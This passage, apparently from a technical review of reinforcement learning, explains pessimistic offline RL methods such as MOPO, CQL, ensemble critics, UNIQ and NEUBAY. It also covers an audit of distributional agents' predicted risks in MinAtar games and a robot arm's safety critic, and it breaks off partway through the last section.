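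MOPO's policy can depart from the recorded behaviour wherever the model seems accurate. Yu and colleagues tested this by training the policy on recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run, but rewarding it for jumping as well. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode. Three methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions had returns of at most 1,070.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs neither a model of the environment nor an estimate of uncertainty. It adds a term to half the critic's squared Bellman error:

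α × ( E[Q(s, a)] for a drawn from μ − E[Q(s, a)] for recorded a )

Here μ is a distribution that favours the actions the critic currently values most. Training therefore lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises those of recorded actions. In a table of values, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × ( μ(a)/β(a) − 1 )

where β(a) is the action's share of the recordings in that state. Suppose μ gives each of the three actions equal probability and α is 0.5. C's value then falls by 20.5 and B's by 0.34, while A's rises by 0.29. The penalty depends on each action's share of the data, not on the number of examples. With 100 times as much data in the same proportions, C's estimate would be ten times as accurate, but its penalty would be the same unless someone lowered α.

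The third form of pessimism uses disagreement among critics. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained N critics and used the lowest of their estimates in the target. Leaving out SAC's reward for randomness, the target is

y = r + γ min over j of Q_j(s′, a′)

If the critics' estimates are roughly Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is about m − kσ, where k is 0.6 for two critics, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding critics therefore increases the penalty slowly and takes a lot of computation, yet this method, SAC-N, needed 500 of them to learn stably on Hopper's medium data.

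An and colleagues traced this to the critics' slopes. Near a recorded action a, the variance of the critics' estimates for a small step of length k in direction w is approximately

k² × wᵀ Var(∇Q_j) w

If all the critics slope the same way in some direction, they also agree about unrecorded actions in that direction, even if the data don't support this, so those actions are not penalized. The researchers' improved method, EDAC, discourages similar gradients among the critics and needs about a tenth as many critics.

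### What pessimism guarantees

For MOPO, let J(π) be a policy's true return and J̃(π) its penalised return in the learned model. Let ε(π) be the total discounted u that the policy is expected to collect there. The guarantee assumes that u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, and that λ is large enough to convert this error into lost return. Then

J(π) − 2λε(π) ≤ J̃(π) ≤ J(π)

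Training picks the policy with the highest J̃, so that policy's true return is at least J(π) − 2λε(π) for every other policy π. It does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the error estimate u is low, which should include the policy that made the recordings. If the best policy goes where u is high, the guarantee is too weak to show how close the agent's return will be to the best policy's.

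The assumption is demanding because u must be an upper bound on the error even where there are no data to check it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the u they used in practice is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. The theory's λ can also make the policy far too cautious. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, one version of the theory sets λ at 99, so a model error of only 0.01 would cancel almost the entire reward for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore treated λ as a setting to tune.

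If α is large enough, CQL guarantees that, with high probability, the critic's average value for the policy is no higher than the policy's true value. The required α shrinks as the number of examples grows. The basic proof also assumes that the recorded policy gave every action a nonzero probability. The bound applies only to the average over the policy's actions, so the critic can still overestimate a particular action, as when A's value rose in the example. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the estimate is useful, since an estimate of minus one million would satisfy it.

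### Ensembles that turn caution into optimism

SAC-N trains all its critics towards the same pessimistic target, a common choice in both offline and ordinary reinforcement learning. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that shared targets can produce optimistic value estimates.

The problem comes from how networks generalise, because fitting a lower value at one point can raise the prediction at another. Suppose the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1 at point X and 5 at point Y, and that lowering the target that depends on Y by 1 raises the prediction at X by 0.8. With γ = 0.5, a pessimistic shared target lowers the value at X by 1 for its own uncertainty but raises it by 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2 because of Y. The value at X therefore rises by 1 overall, which rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it.

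If each critic instead has its own target, the errors propagate separately and the agent measures their spread at the end. Assuming the errors at X and Y are independent, the standard deviation at X is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2. A standard deviation is never negative, so subtracting it cannot give an action a bonus. Shared targets gave at least one action a bonus in 221 of 1,000 randomly generated toy problems.

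Ghasemipour and colleagues built MSG, a method with independent targets, and tested it with 64 critics. On the two largest AntMaze tasks, it scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), previously the strongest method. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

The evidence from the running robots is less clear. Increasing the number of critics from 4 to 64 worsened the shared-minimum version's results on 7 of 12 datasets, whereas An and colleagues found that adding critics improved results with the same type of target. The two groups used different implementations and settings, which may explain the conflict.

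Critics trained on independent targets still need suitable data. If the recordings contain only expert behaviour, the critics have no examples of bad actions, so they can't learn that unfamiliar actions may be bad. On such data, MSG also needed a penalty like CQL's. Sharing most parameters between ensemble members saves computation, but ensembles built this way were unreliable on AntMaze.

Penalties based on learned models can miss the error too. On Hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO scored 23.7, while the same algorithm without the penalty scored 56.0 and copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. The unpenalised runs varied widely, so the exact difference means little, but the penalty didn't protect the policy from the model's errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.80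 between model disagreement and error on one HalfCheetah dataset. That makes disagreement useful for ranking predictions, but the guarantee needs an upper bound on the error, which a correlation can't provide.

### Choosing how cautious to be

Ni and colleagues also changed only the size of the penalty in a model-based method. They used D4RL's running robots and NeoRL, a similar benchmark with less varied recordings.

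| Penalty coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

Strong penalties did the most harm on low-quality data, significantly reducing scores on six of eight such datasets. Random recordings cover many actions but contain few good sequences, so an agent has to combine and improve on what it has seen. A heavy penalty discourages this. The comparison somewhat favours using no penalty, because the researchers tuned the method's other settings without one.

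The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On Hopper's medium data, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Each dataset that benefited substantially needed a different coefficient, so someone has to choose the coefficient for each one.

Researchers usually choose these settings by running the trained policies in the real environment and keeping the settings that perform best. Ni and colleagues acknowledge doing this and describe it as common practice, including for the methods they compared with their own. Published scores therefore show what a method can achieve with the right settings. An engineer who has only the recordings can't run this test and may do much worse.

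Relying less on the critic's estimates can reduce excessive caution. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines CQL-style pessimism with targets that use several recorded steps instead of one. This keeps the values closer to those of the recorded policy, and the method consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL.

### Replacing the minimum with a set

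Taking the minimum for each action separately can be more pessimistic than any of the critics. Suppose one critic assigns 10 to left and 4 to right, while another assigns 4 to left and 10 to right. SAC-N assigns 4 to both actions, so it values a policy that picks between them with equal probability at 4, while each critic values that policy at 7.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by defining a set U(s) of plausible value lists, each containing one value for every action. The target uses the list that is worst for the policy as a whole:

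y = r + γ min over q in U(s′) of Σ π(a)q(a)

As before, this leaves out SAC's reward for randomness. The shape of the set determines the degree of pessimism. A box, which allows every combination of the actions' individual highs and lows, reproduces SAC-N and gives 4 in the example. The convex hull allows only weighted averages of the critics' lists and gives 7. The third option is an ellipsoid fitted to the critics' mean values m and their covariance matrix K, for which the worst value is

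π·m − Υ√(πᵀKπ)

The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's overall value, so errors that cancel between actions add no penalty. Υ sets the size of the ellipsoid. Covering 90% of the critics worked better than covering all of them, probably because it excluded outliers. A single network with a random extra input, called an Epinet, can supply the mean and covariance with much less computation.

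The table shows normalised returns for three tasks with small and large datasets. In RiverSwim, the agent must swim against a current through a short chain of states.

| Task and dataset | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 examples per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 examples per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole, 1,000 steps | 76 | 74 | 79 |
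| CartPole, 100,000 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce, and the gain was by far the largest on LunarLander. The box also made policies less random during training. This fits the left-right example, where mixing the two actions raises the policy's worst-case value under the convex hull but not under the box.

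More data doesn't help if the recorded policy avoided certain actions, as with the car trained only on dry roads. Chenreddy and Delage give the example of an operator who replaces machines early, so the records contain almost nothing about how old machines perform. To study this, they recorded data using policies with different levels of risk aversion. On LunarLander, the ellipsoid method averaged slightly more with data from risk-seeking policies (103) than with data from risk-averse ones (99).

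They also tested on five Atari games, where the Epinet version ranked among the top three methods in each. But all their tasks have a short list of possible actions, so the results don't show whether the sets would beat SAC-N on D4RL's running robots, whose actions are continuous. Every critic also still trains towards the same pessimistic target. Comparing the sets with SAC-N can't show how much this matters, because SAC-N's critics share a target too.

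### Conformal prediction as a scale for doubt

A disagreement of 5 between critics may be large in one task and trivial in another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) sets the scale using conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a range that should contain a new outcome.

The split version works as follows:

1. Train a predictor on part of the data and hold out the rest.
2. Calculate the size of the predictor's error on each held-out example.
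3. Sort these n errors. For 90% coverage, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q̂.
4. For a new example, give the range from the prediction minus q̂ to the prediction plus q̂.

With 99 held-out examples, q̂ is the 90th smallest error. If the new example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q̂. The argument doesn't require Gaussian errors or even a good predictor, although a bad predictor gives a wide range.

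Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the held-out and new examples would be equally likely in any order. An offline agent breaks this condition when its new policy visits different states from the recorded one. The dependence between consecutive steps of an episode can also break it. Even when the condition holds, 90% coverage is an average over all examples. If 5% of a robot's steps are on ice, the predicted range could miss the true value on every one of them and still reach 90% overall.

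UNIQ builds on IQL, which avoids asking the critic about unrecorded actions. IQL learns the value V of a state from the values Q of its recorded actions by minimising

|τ − 1{Q < V}| × (Q − V)²

At τ = 0.5, V is the average over recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best one. IQL uses the same τ everywhere. UNIQ lowers τ in states where an ensemble of value networks disagrees. If σ(s) is the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates,

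u(s) = σ(s)/q̂

τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) / (1 + exp(b(u(s) − 1)))

Here q̂ comes from the errors |r + γV(s′) − V(s)| on held-out steps, and b controls how sharply τ changes with disagreement. Suppose τ ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, b is 2 and q̂ is 4. A disagreement of 2 gives τ ≈ 0.79, and one of 8 gives τ ≈ 0.55.

The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to τ(s), because q̂ bounds one-step errors on the recordings, not the error in a state's value. Upadhyay acknowledges that q̂ acts as a scale factor for the whole task and provides no guarantee for individual states. Scaling by q̂ may even adjust caution in the wrong direction, because random rewards make one-step errors larger. In a noisier environment, q̂ therefore rises and the same disagreement produces less caution.

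Over nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, against 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, which Upadhyay estimates needs ten times as much memory. On Hopper's medium-replay data, UNIQ averaged 101.6 over three training runs, but a separate test of the method's components lists 59.3 for the first run. The other two runs would have had to average about 123, well above any Hopper score in the paper, so the 101.6 and the 59.3 were probably scored in different ways. If the main results use the best score reached during training, finding it required access to the real environment.

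UNIQ also subtracts κσ(s) from the values used in the critic's targets. In single runs, κ = 1 scored 77.4 on Walker2d's medium data but 13.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data, where κ = 0 scored 58.1. Upadhyay therefore chose κ separately for each task, using returns in held-out recordings. This requires no new interaction with the environment, but those returns come from the policy that produced the recordings, so it is unclear how they could be used to find the best κ for a new policy.

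### Averaging over plausible worlds

Pessimistic methods, like robust Markov decision processes, optimise the policy for the worst environment that fits the data. Bayesian methods instead assign each plausible environment a probability and maximise the average return over them. Domain randomisation has the same objective, but engineers choose the range of environments, whereas the probabilities in Bayesian methods depend on the data.

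Like the adaptive legged robots, a Bayesian agent normally needs memory to work out which environment it is in. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) proves that a pessimistic policy without memory can do arbitrarily badly by this measure.

An example adapted from Ni and colleagues shows why. Two slot machines each pay 0 or 1 per play. In the recorded data, the first pays half the time and the second is never played. The second is equally likely to be a machine that pays 20% of the time or one that pays 80% of the time, and the agent has 100 plays. A pessimistic agent stays with the first machine and earns 50 on average. An adaptive agent can try the second machine ten times, which almost always reveals its type, and then use the better one. It earns about 47 if the second machine is bad and 80 if it is good, or 63.5 on average.

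Scaling this up is difficult because removing the penalty brings back the overestimation it was meant to prevent. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, controls it with long imagined sequences. A sequence of H steps gives the target

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q

where Q is the critic's estimate at the last step. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Long sequences therefore replace the critic's errors with those of the learned model, and the method works only if the model stays accurate.

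NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment and uses a single one throughout each imagined sequence. It ends a sequence when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Uncertainty still limits what the agent learns from, but it no longer lowers the reward. Long sequences were essential to NEUBAY's performance. Lowering the disagreement limit from the maximum in the recorded data to the 90th percentile made sequences much shorter and reduced the average D4RL running score from 80.1 to 22.5.

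The table compares NEUBAY with the best pessimistic method on each benchmark. For AntMaze and the robotic object-handling tasks in Adroit, it includes only methods that learn a model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running robots | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the lower average on every benchmark, although it set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. When the data is narrow, the models have little basis for predicting what happens outside it, so the average of their predictions can be no better than a guess.

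The benchmarks are also a weak test of adaptation, because the agent acts in the same environment that produced the recordings. Removing NEUBAY's memory lowered its average score on D4RL's running robots only from 80.1 to 75.8 and slightly raised it on NeoRL. But on the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY had any success, removing the memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to policies that keep learning after deployment. A penalty that makes an action almost impossible can prevent the agent from ever collecting evidence that the action is good. They argue that training on recorded data should instead prepare a policy to remember, explore and correct its mistakes.

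As with the legged robots, adaptation works best when the first mistakes do little harm. The adaptive gambler loses about 3 points by testing a bad machine and gains 30 by finding a good one. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings.

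## Checking predicted risk against real outcomes in Atari-style games

Pessimistic offline agents rely on an estimate of their own error. The Delft drone and similar risk-averse controllers rely instead on the return distribution that a network has learned for each action. If that distribution wrongly includes a tail of very low returns, the controller gives up reward unnecessarily, and if it misses a real one, the controller isn't cautious enough. The robot experiments counted collisions, but those counts don't show whether the predicted distributions were right.

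In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) compared predicted distributions with real outcomes in MinAtar's miniature versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. A program can restart such a game from the same position thousands of times and record what follows each action, which is hardly possible with a drone. At each step, the game had a 10% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

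Prasad trained 33 agents with three algorithms. Fifteen used QR-DQN, which learns a fixed set of quantiles. Nine used IQN, the same type of network as the Delft drone, and nine used C51, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns.

### Finding predictions that could change a decision

A network can be wrong about two actions in the same way without affecting the choice between them. Prasad therefore looked for states where the predicted distributions imply a trade-off, with one action better in bad outcomes and the other better in good ones. The measure is the excess Wasserstein gap between the two actions with the highest predicted means, μ₁ and μ₂:

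gap = W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|

For networks that learn quantiles, the Wasserstein distance W₁ is the average absolute difference between matching quantiles. The following example has three actions with four quantiles each.

| Action | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Steady | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Poor | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

For bold and steady, W₁ is (3 + 1 + 2 + 6)/4 = 3. Their means differ by 1, so the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. An agent that maximises the mean picks bold, while one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 picks steady, because steady's lowest two quantiles average 4 and bold's average 2.

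For steady and poor, W₁ is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, which equals the difference in means, so the gap is zero. Steady is better at every quantile, and it ranks higher by the mean, CVaR and the entropic measure. In general, the gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile.

### Two thousand restarts

The audit of each agent had four steps:

1. Let the trained agent play, save 2,000 different states and rank them by predicted gap.
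2. Select 49 states from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.
3. For each of the two actions, restart the game 2,000 times from the saved state, take that action and then follow the agent's usual policy until the game ends or 1,000 steps have passed.
4. Calculate the gap between the two sets of real returns and compare it with the prediction.

The calculated gap is uncertain, so Prasad used separate tests to confirm and refute predicted trade-offs. To confirm one, Prasad checked whether the real gap exceeded the gaps that arise when a single action's returns are split at random into two halves, which differ only by noise. To refute one, Prasad resampled the real returns many times, recalculated the gap each time and checked whether the predicted gap exceeded 97.5% of the results. A correction for running many tests limited the expected share of false verdicts to 10%. Many predictions,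 especially small ones, were neither confirmed nor refuted.

Two earlier versions of Prasad's audit gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying a saved game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. The outcomes appeared to involve no chance, and every predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed the error only because a game with randomly appearing objects had become predictable. The final version gives each copy a new random seed.

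The next version used only 200 restarts and counted a prediction as confirmed if the measured gap in real outcomes exceeded 0.05. Two-thirds of the predictions passed, but only because of noise. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the measured gap is above zero even when the true gap is zero. In one highly variable Breakout state, 5% of these false gaps exceeded about 0.22. Noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 2,000 restarts would lower that 0.22 to about 0.07.

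### Large predictions without matching risks

The table shows the share of predicted trade-offs in the top 2% that the audit refuted.

| Game | QR-DQN | C51 | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 84% | 81% | 64% |
| Seaquest | 84% | 95% | 79% |
| Asterix | 66% | 57% | 40% |

After correction for multiple tests, the audit confirmed none of these agents' 1,617 predictions. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return, yet the network predicted a gap of up to 0.44. These states made up 20% of QR-DQN's top-ranked Breakout states.

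Hidden information doesn't explain the result, although part of a game's state may be hidden from the agent, which would justify some predicted spread. Among top-ranked states where hidden information made little difference, the audit still refuted 80% of QR-DQN's predictions in Breakout and 91% in Asterix.

To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built a ten-step corridor in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain 0.5 points and a gamble. The gamble pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability, and the agent can see g in advance. Both choices have the same mean payoff, so any g above zero creates a trade-off of known size. The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states (97%), and g was zero in the other four. The correlation between predicted and real gaps was 0.92, compared with roughly zero in the games. A second corridor with much smaller gambles gave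 similar results.

The audit therefore works, and a quantile network can learn real risks. But the corridor is an easy case, because the agent sees the size of each gamble and learns its result immediately. Prasad acknowledges having no similar control for faint risks that emerge from a game's dynamics.

The near-zero correlation in the games is also weaker evidence than it seems. Prasad shuffled each agent's predictions among its audited states, and the audit refuted 81% of the largest predictions, about the same as the 79% without shuffling. If hardly any state has a real trade-off, large predictions will be wrong whichever states they are assigned to. The games are thus strong evidence that the networks raise false alarms, but little evidence about whether they would miss a real trade-off.

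### Choosing by predicted CVaR

One action can have a better CVaR than another without a trade-off if its mean is also better. Prasad took the top-ranked states where the real CVaR clearly differed between actions and checked whether choosing by the network's predicted CVaR or by its predicted mean gave the action with the better real CVaR. The results below are for QR-DQN at α = 0.1. The loss is the average shortfall in real CVaR compared with the better action.

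| Game | States | Correct by predicted CVaR | Correct by predicted mean | Loss by CVaR / by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 / 1.36 |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 / 0.30 |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 / 0.26 |

Predicted CVaR was useful in Breakout but worse than chance in Seaquest. IQN's CVaR was also useful in Breakout, but it was no better than chance in Seaquest and worse than its predicted mean in Asterix. C51's CVaR did worse than its predicted mean in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell in advance when predicted CVaR would help.

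The success in Breakout doesn't show that the network learned risk trade-offs. Without a real trade-off, the action with the better CVaR also has the better mean, so an agent using accurate means would have chosen it too. The predicted means must have been wrong in many of these states, and the low quantiles happened to give a better ranking of the actions.

The way Prasad selected the states may explain the result in Seaquest. When the predicted gap is large, the predicted CVaR and mean are likely to favour different actions. If they always disagreed, one would be right whenever the other was wrong, and their success rates would add up to 100%. In Seaquest the rates add up to 97%, so the network's low quantiles may not be systematically reversed, just less accurate than its means.

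### Miscalibrated or uninformative

A wrong estimate can still be useful if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose a network predicts gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 in states where the real gaps are 0.1 and 0.2. Its predictions are miscalibrated, but dividing them by four corrects them. If instead the real gap is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2 whichever value the network predicts, the predictions are uninformative, and the best correction replaces both with the average, 0.15. The corrected predictions are calibrated but can't distinguish the states, like the constant 30% forecast of rain.

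To find out which problem the networks had, Prasad fitted the best correction that kept the predictions in the same order on some states and tested it on others. In the corridor, the corrected predictions identified 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs, and the audit refuted none of them. In the games, the only correction that reduced refutations shrank the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the network then predicted no trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the information was missing. But predicting no trade-offs is nearly correct in a game that has hardly any, so this test can't fully determine whether the network lacked information or the game had too few trade-offs to predict.

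Two other fixes failed to make the predictions reliable. Prasad trained QR-DQN agents to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25 at each step, and the audit refuted 88% to 98% of their top predictions. Averaging an ensemble of five networks instead of using a single network reduced the share refuted from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The ensemble also produced eight confirmed trade-offs, all in Breakout.

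### Where false spread comes from

All three algorithms train on targets built from their own predictions, r + γZ(s′, a′), while the policy that determines a′ keeps changing. An error in the shape of one state's distribution can therefore spread to the states that lead to it. Prasad considers this the likely cause. The network wasn't too simple, because the same type of network could fit the real returns when trained on them directly.

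However, the corridor agents also trained on their own predictions and learned the risks almost perfectly. Training this way doesn't always produce false trade-offs, and the errors may build up only in longer episodes or under more complicated dynamics.

More training didn't make QR-DQN's top predictions more reliable in Breakout. The audit refuted 81% of them after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, although the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The false trade-offs also varied from one agent to another. For a typical top prediction, the other four QR-DQN agents trained on the same game predicted a gap only 3.8% as large in the same state. If the gap came from the game itself, it should have appeared in all five agents' predictions.

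These findings conflict with a common interpretation of learned distributions. Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022) write in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* that the spread can mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty early in training but mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty afterwards. In Prasad's agents, the largest predicted gaps grew during training, even though the real gaps were close to zero.

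An ensemble of quantile networks offers a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, as Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*. Let θ be a network's estimate of the return at quantile level τ. The total variance over levels and networks is

Var over τ of (average θ over networks) + average over τ of (Var of θ over networks)

The left-hand term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the right-hand one estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network predicts quantiles of 0, 10 and 20 and another predicts 4, 10 and 16. Their averages are 2, 10 and 18, and the variance of those averages gives an aleatoric estimate of about 42.7. The variances between the networks are 4, 0 and 4, and their mean gives an epistemic estimate of about 2.7. If the true return is always 10, as it might be once the ball is lost in Breakout, there is no aleatoric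 uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate is still much larger than the epistemic one, because the formula attributes any spread that the networks share to the environment.

Selection makes the problem look worse among the states with the largest predicted gaps. If real gaps are near zero and predicted gaps vary because of errors, ranking states by predicted gap puts the largest errors first. The offline agent in the earlier example chose the worst action half the time for the same reason. But these states still matter in practice, because an engineer looking for risky states would also start with them, and a controller that uses CVaR departs from the risk-neutral choice mainly where predicted gaps are large.

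### What the theory guarantees

Quantile learning can converge to the wrong distribution. Suppose a network predicts two quantiles, at levels 0.25 and 0.75, for a state whose return is 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8. Both quantiles are 10, so the prediction leaves out the chance of getting 0. The network also predicts a guaranteed return of 10 for any earlier state that leads there, and more training doesn't correct this.

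*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proves that quantile learning for a fixed policy converges when the estimates are stored in a table, though there may be several end points. Using more quantiles reduces the error. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a rate of convergence. With m quantiles and T updates, the distance from the end point shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/T), so four times as many quantiles need about four times as many updates for the same accuracy.

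The audit's agents used neural networks and changed their policies as they learned, so its results don't contradict these guarantees. Cheng and colleagues also assume that rewards vary smoothly, whereas the games award whole points. The limits of quantile learning can't fully explain the false trade-offs, because C51 had them too and doesn't use quantiles.

### Useful means from inaccurate distributions

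Agents can benefit from learning a distribution even if they only use its mean, as Loon's balloon controller did. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) shows that quantile learning can estimate the mean return better than the classical method. But the shape of the distribution can be badly wrong even when the mean is accurate. In one test in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), a training method collapsed the distribution but still estimated the mean about as well as methods that fitted the distribution well. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the predicted tails are right. Across Prasad's 33 agents, scores had almost no correlation with the share of refuted predictions.

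The practical benefit of a distributional critic also varies between tasks. In *FLAG* (2026), replacing a distributional critic with an ordinary one lowered the normalised return of a simulated running dog from 0.68 to 0.58, although the confidence intervals overlapped. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) found that their distributional critic gave about the same returns as ordinary SAC on four simulated robots.

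They also compared the learned distributions with real returns, which extends the evidence beyond small games. The table shows their results for IQN, including the share of real returns that fell inside its predicted 80% range.

| Robot | Predicted spread divided by real spread | Real returns inside the 80% range | Inside after removing the error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 5% | 97% |
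| Walker2d | 4.9 | 46% | 100% |
| Hopper | 11.2 | 24% | 100% |
| Ant | 1.2 | 27% | 85% |

IQN's distributions were too wide on every robot and often centred in the wrong place. The error in the centre is partly deliberate, because the algorithms train on the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overestimation. Haußmann and Kandemir's method came closest to good calibration, with exactly 80% of returns inside the range on Ant. That figure also depends on removing the error in the mean. Without this correction, the range contained only 3% of returns.

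Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Value Flows*, using a generative model instead of quantiles. On a simulated task with a window and a drawer, the predicted distribution closely resembled the real one, and the Wasserstein distance between the two was a third of that for the best competing method. This comparison pooled 5,000 trajectories, so it doesn't test whether predicted differences between two actions in the same state are real. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

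### From games to robots

The audit has one author, Prasad, and included no robots. Its only full-scale Atari test used two ready-made QR-DQN agents. The audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only two of 14 in Seaquest, where the predicted gaps were very small. Both agents had trained without randomly repeated actions, so they had little chance to learn about the randomness that Prasad added for the test.

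The results don't show that the Delft drone's predictions were wrong. Poles hidden between its sensor beams may create larger and more regular risks than a miniature video game does. The corridor experiment suggests that quantile networks can learn such risks when the observations reveal them. But the drone's level of caution depends only on the predicted spread, so it would slow down unnecessarily if that spread didn't reflect real risk.

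An engineer could run the same audit in the drone's simulator. Prasad's audit took 9.6 million restarts and cost less than $9 in computing time, though a flight simulator would be slower. Repeating it with a real drone would be much harder. If each action were tested in 50 flights and returns varied as much as in the Breakout state described earlier, noise alone would produce gaps above about 0.44 in 5% of comparisons. The false gap the network predicted after the ball was lost was no larger than that, so 50 flights per action could not reliably expose such an error.

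## A robot arm that switches to a recovery policy when it is unsure

The return distributions in the Atari-style games were often wrong, but an inaccurate estimate can still help a robot if its only use is to decide when to override the policy. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes such a system for a robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector. The arm learns on real hardware, where it can press too hard or hit other parts of the motherboard. It starts from 50 successful demonstrations and improves by trial and error.

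Before each action, a second network called the safety critic estimates the risk of a violation and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. If either number is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over and moves the arm away from danger.

### The risk value

Let c be 1 if a step violates a safety rule and 0 otherwise. The risk value of an action is the discounted probability that a violation will follow if the robot takes that action and then continues with its policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

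Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

The factor 1 − c ends the calculation at the first violation, so the value stays between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 10 steps gives a risk of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, and one in 100 steps gives 0.37. The arm acts ten times a second and switches to recovery at a risk of 0.65. Even a certain violation therefore doesn't trigger recovery until it is about four seconds away, in a task that lasts at most twelve seconds.

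On the real robot, people marked the first moment of failure in each recorded run, and the critic learned to predict these failures from earlier steps.

### Four outputs instead of one

SEVI's critic predicts the risk and estimates how much evidence supports that prediction, whereas an ordinary critic would output only the risk. It does both with a single network, using evidential regression, a method from *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019).

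The critic first converts the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, y, to a scale without limits, z = ln(y/(1 − y)). It treats z as a draw from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance v are both unknown. Its four outputs, m, ν, α and β, describe what those two numbers might be:

v ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ Gaussian(m, v/ν)

The output m is the best estimate of μ. Amini and colleagues interpret ν as a number of "virtual observations" behind that estimate, so a larger ν means more evidence. The outputs α and β describe the noise. Three quantities follow:

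- The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−m)).
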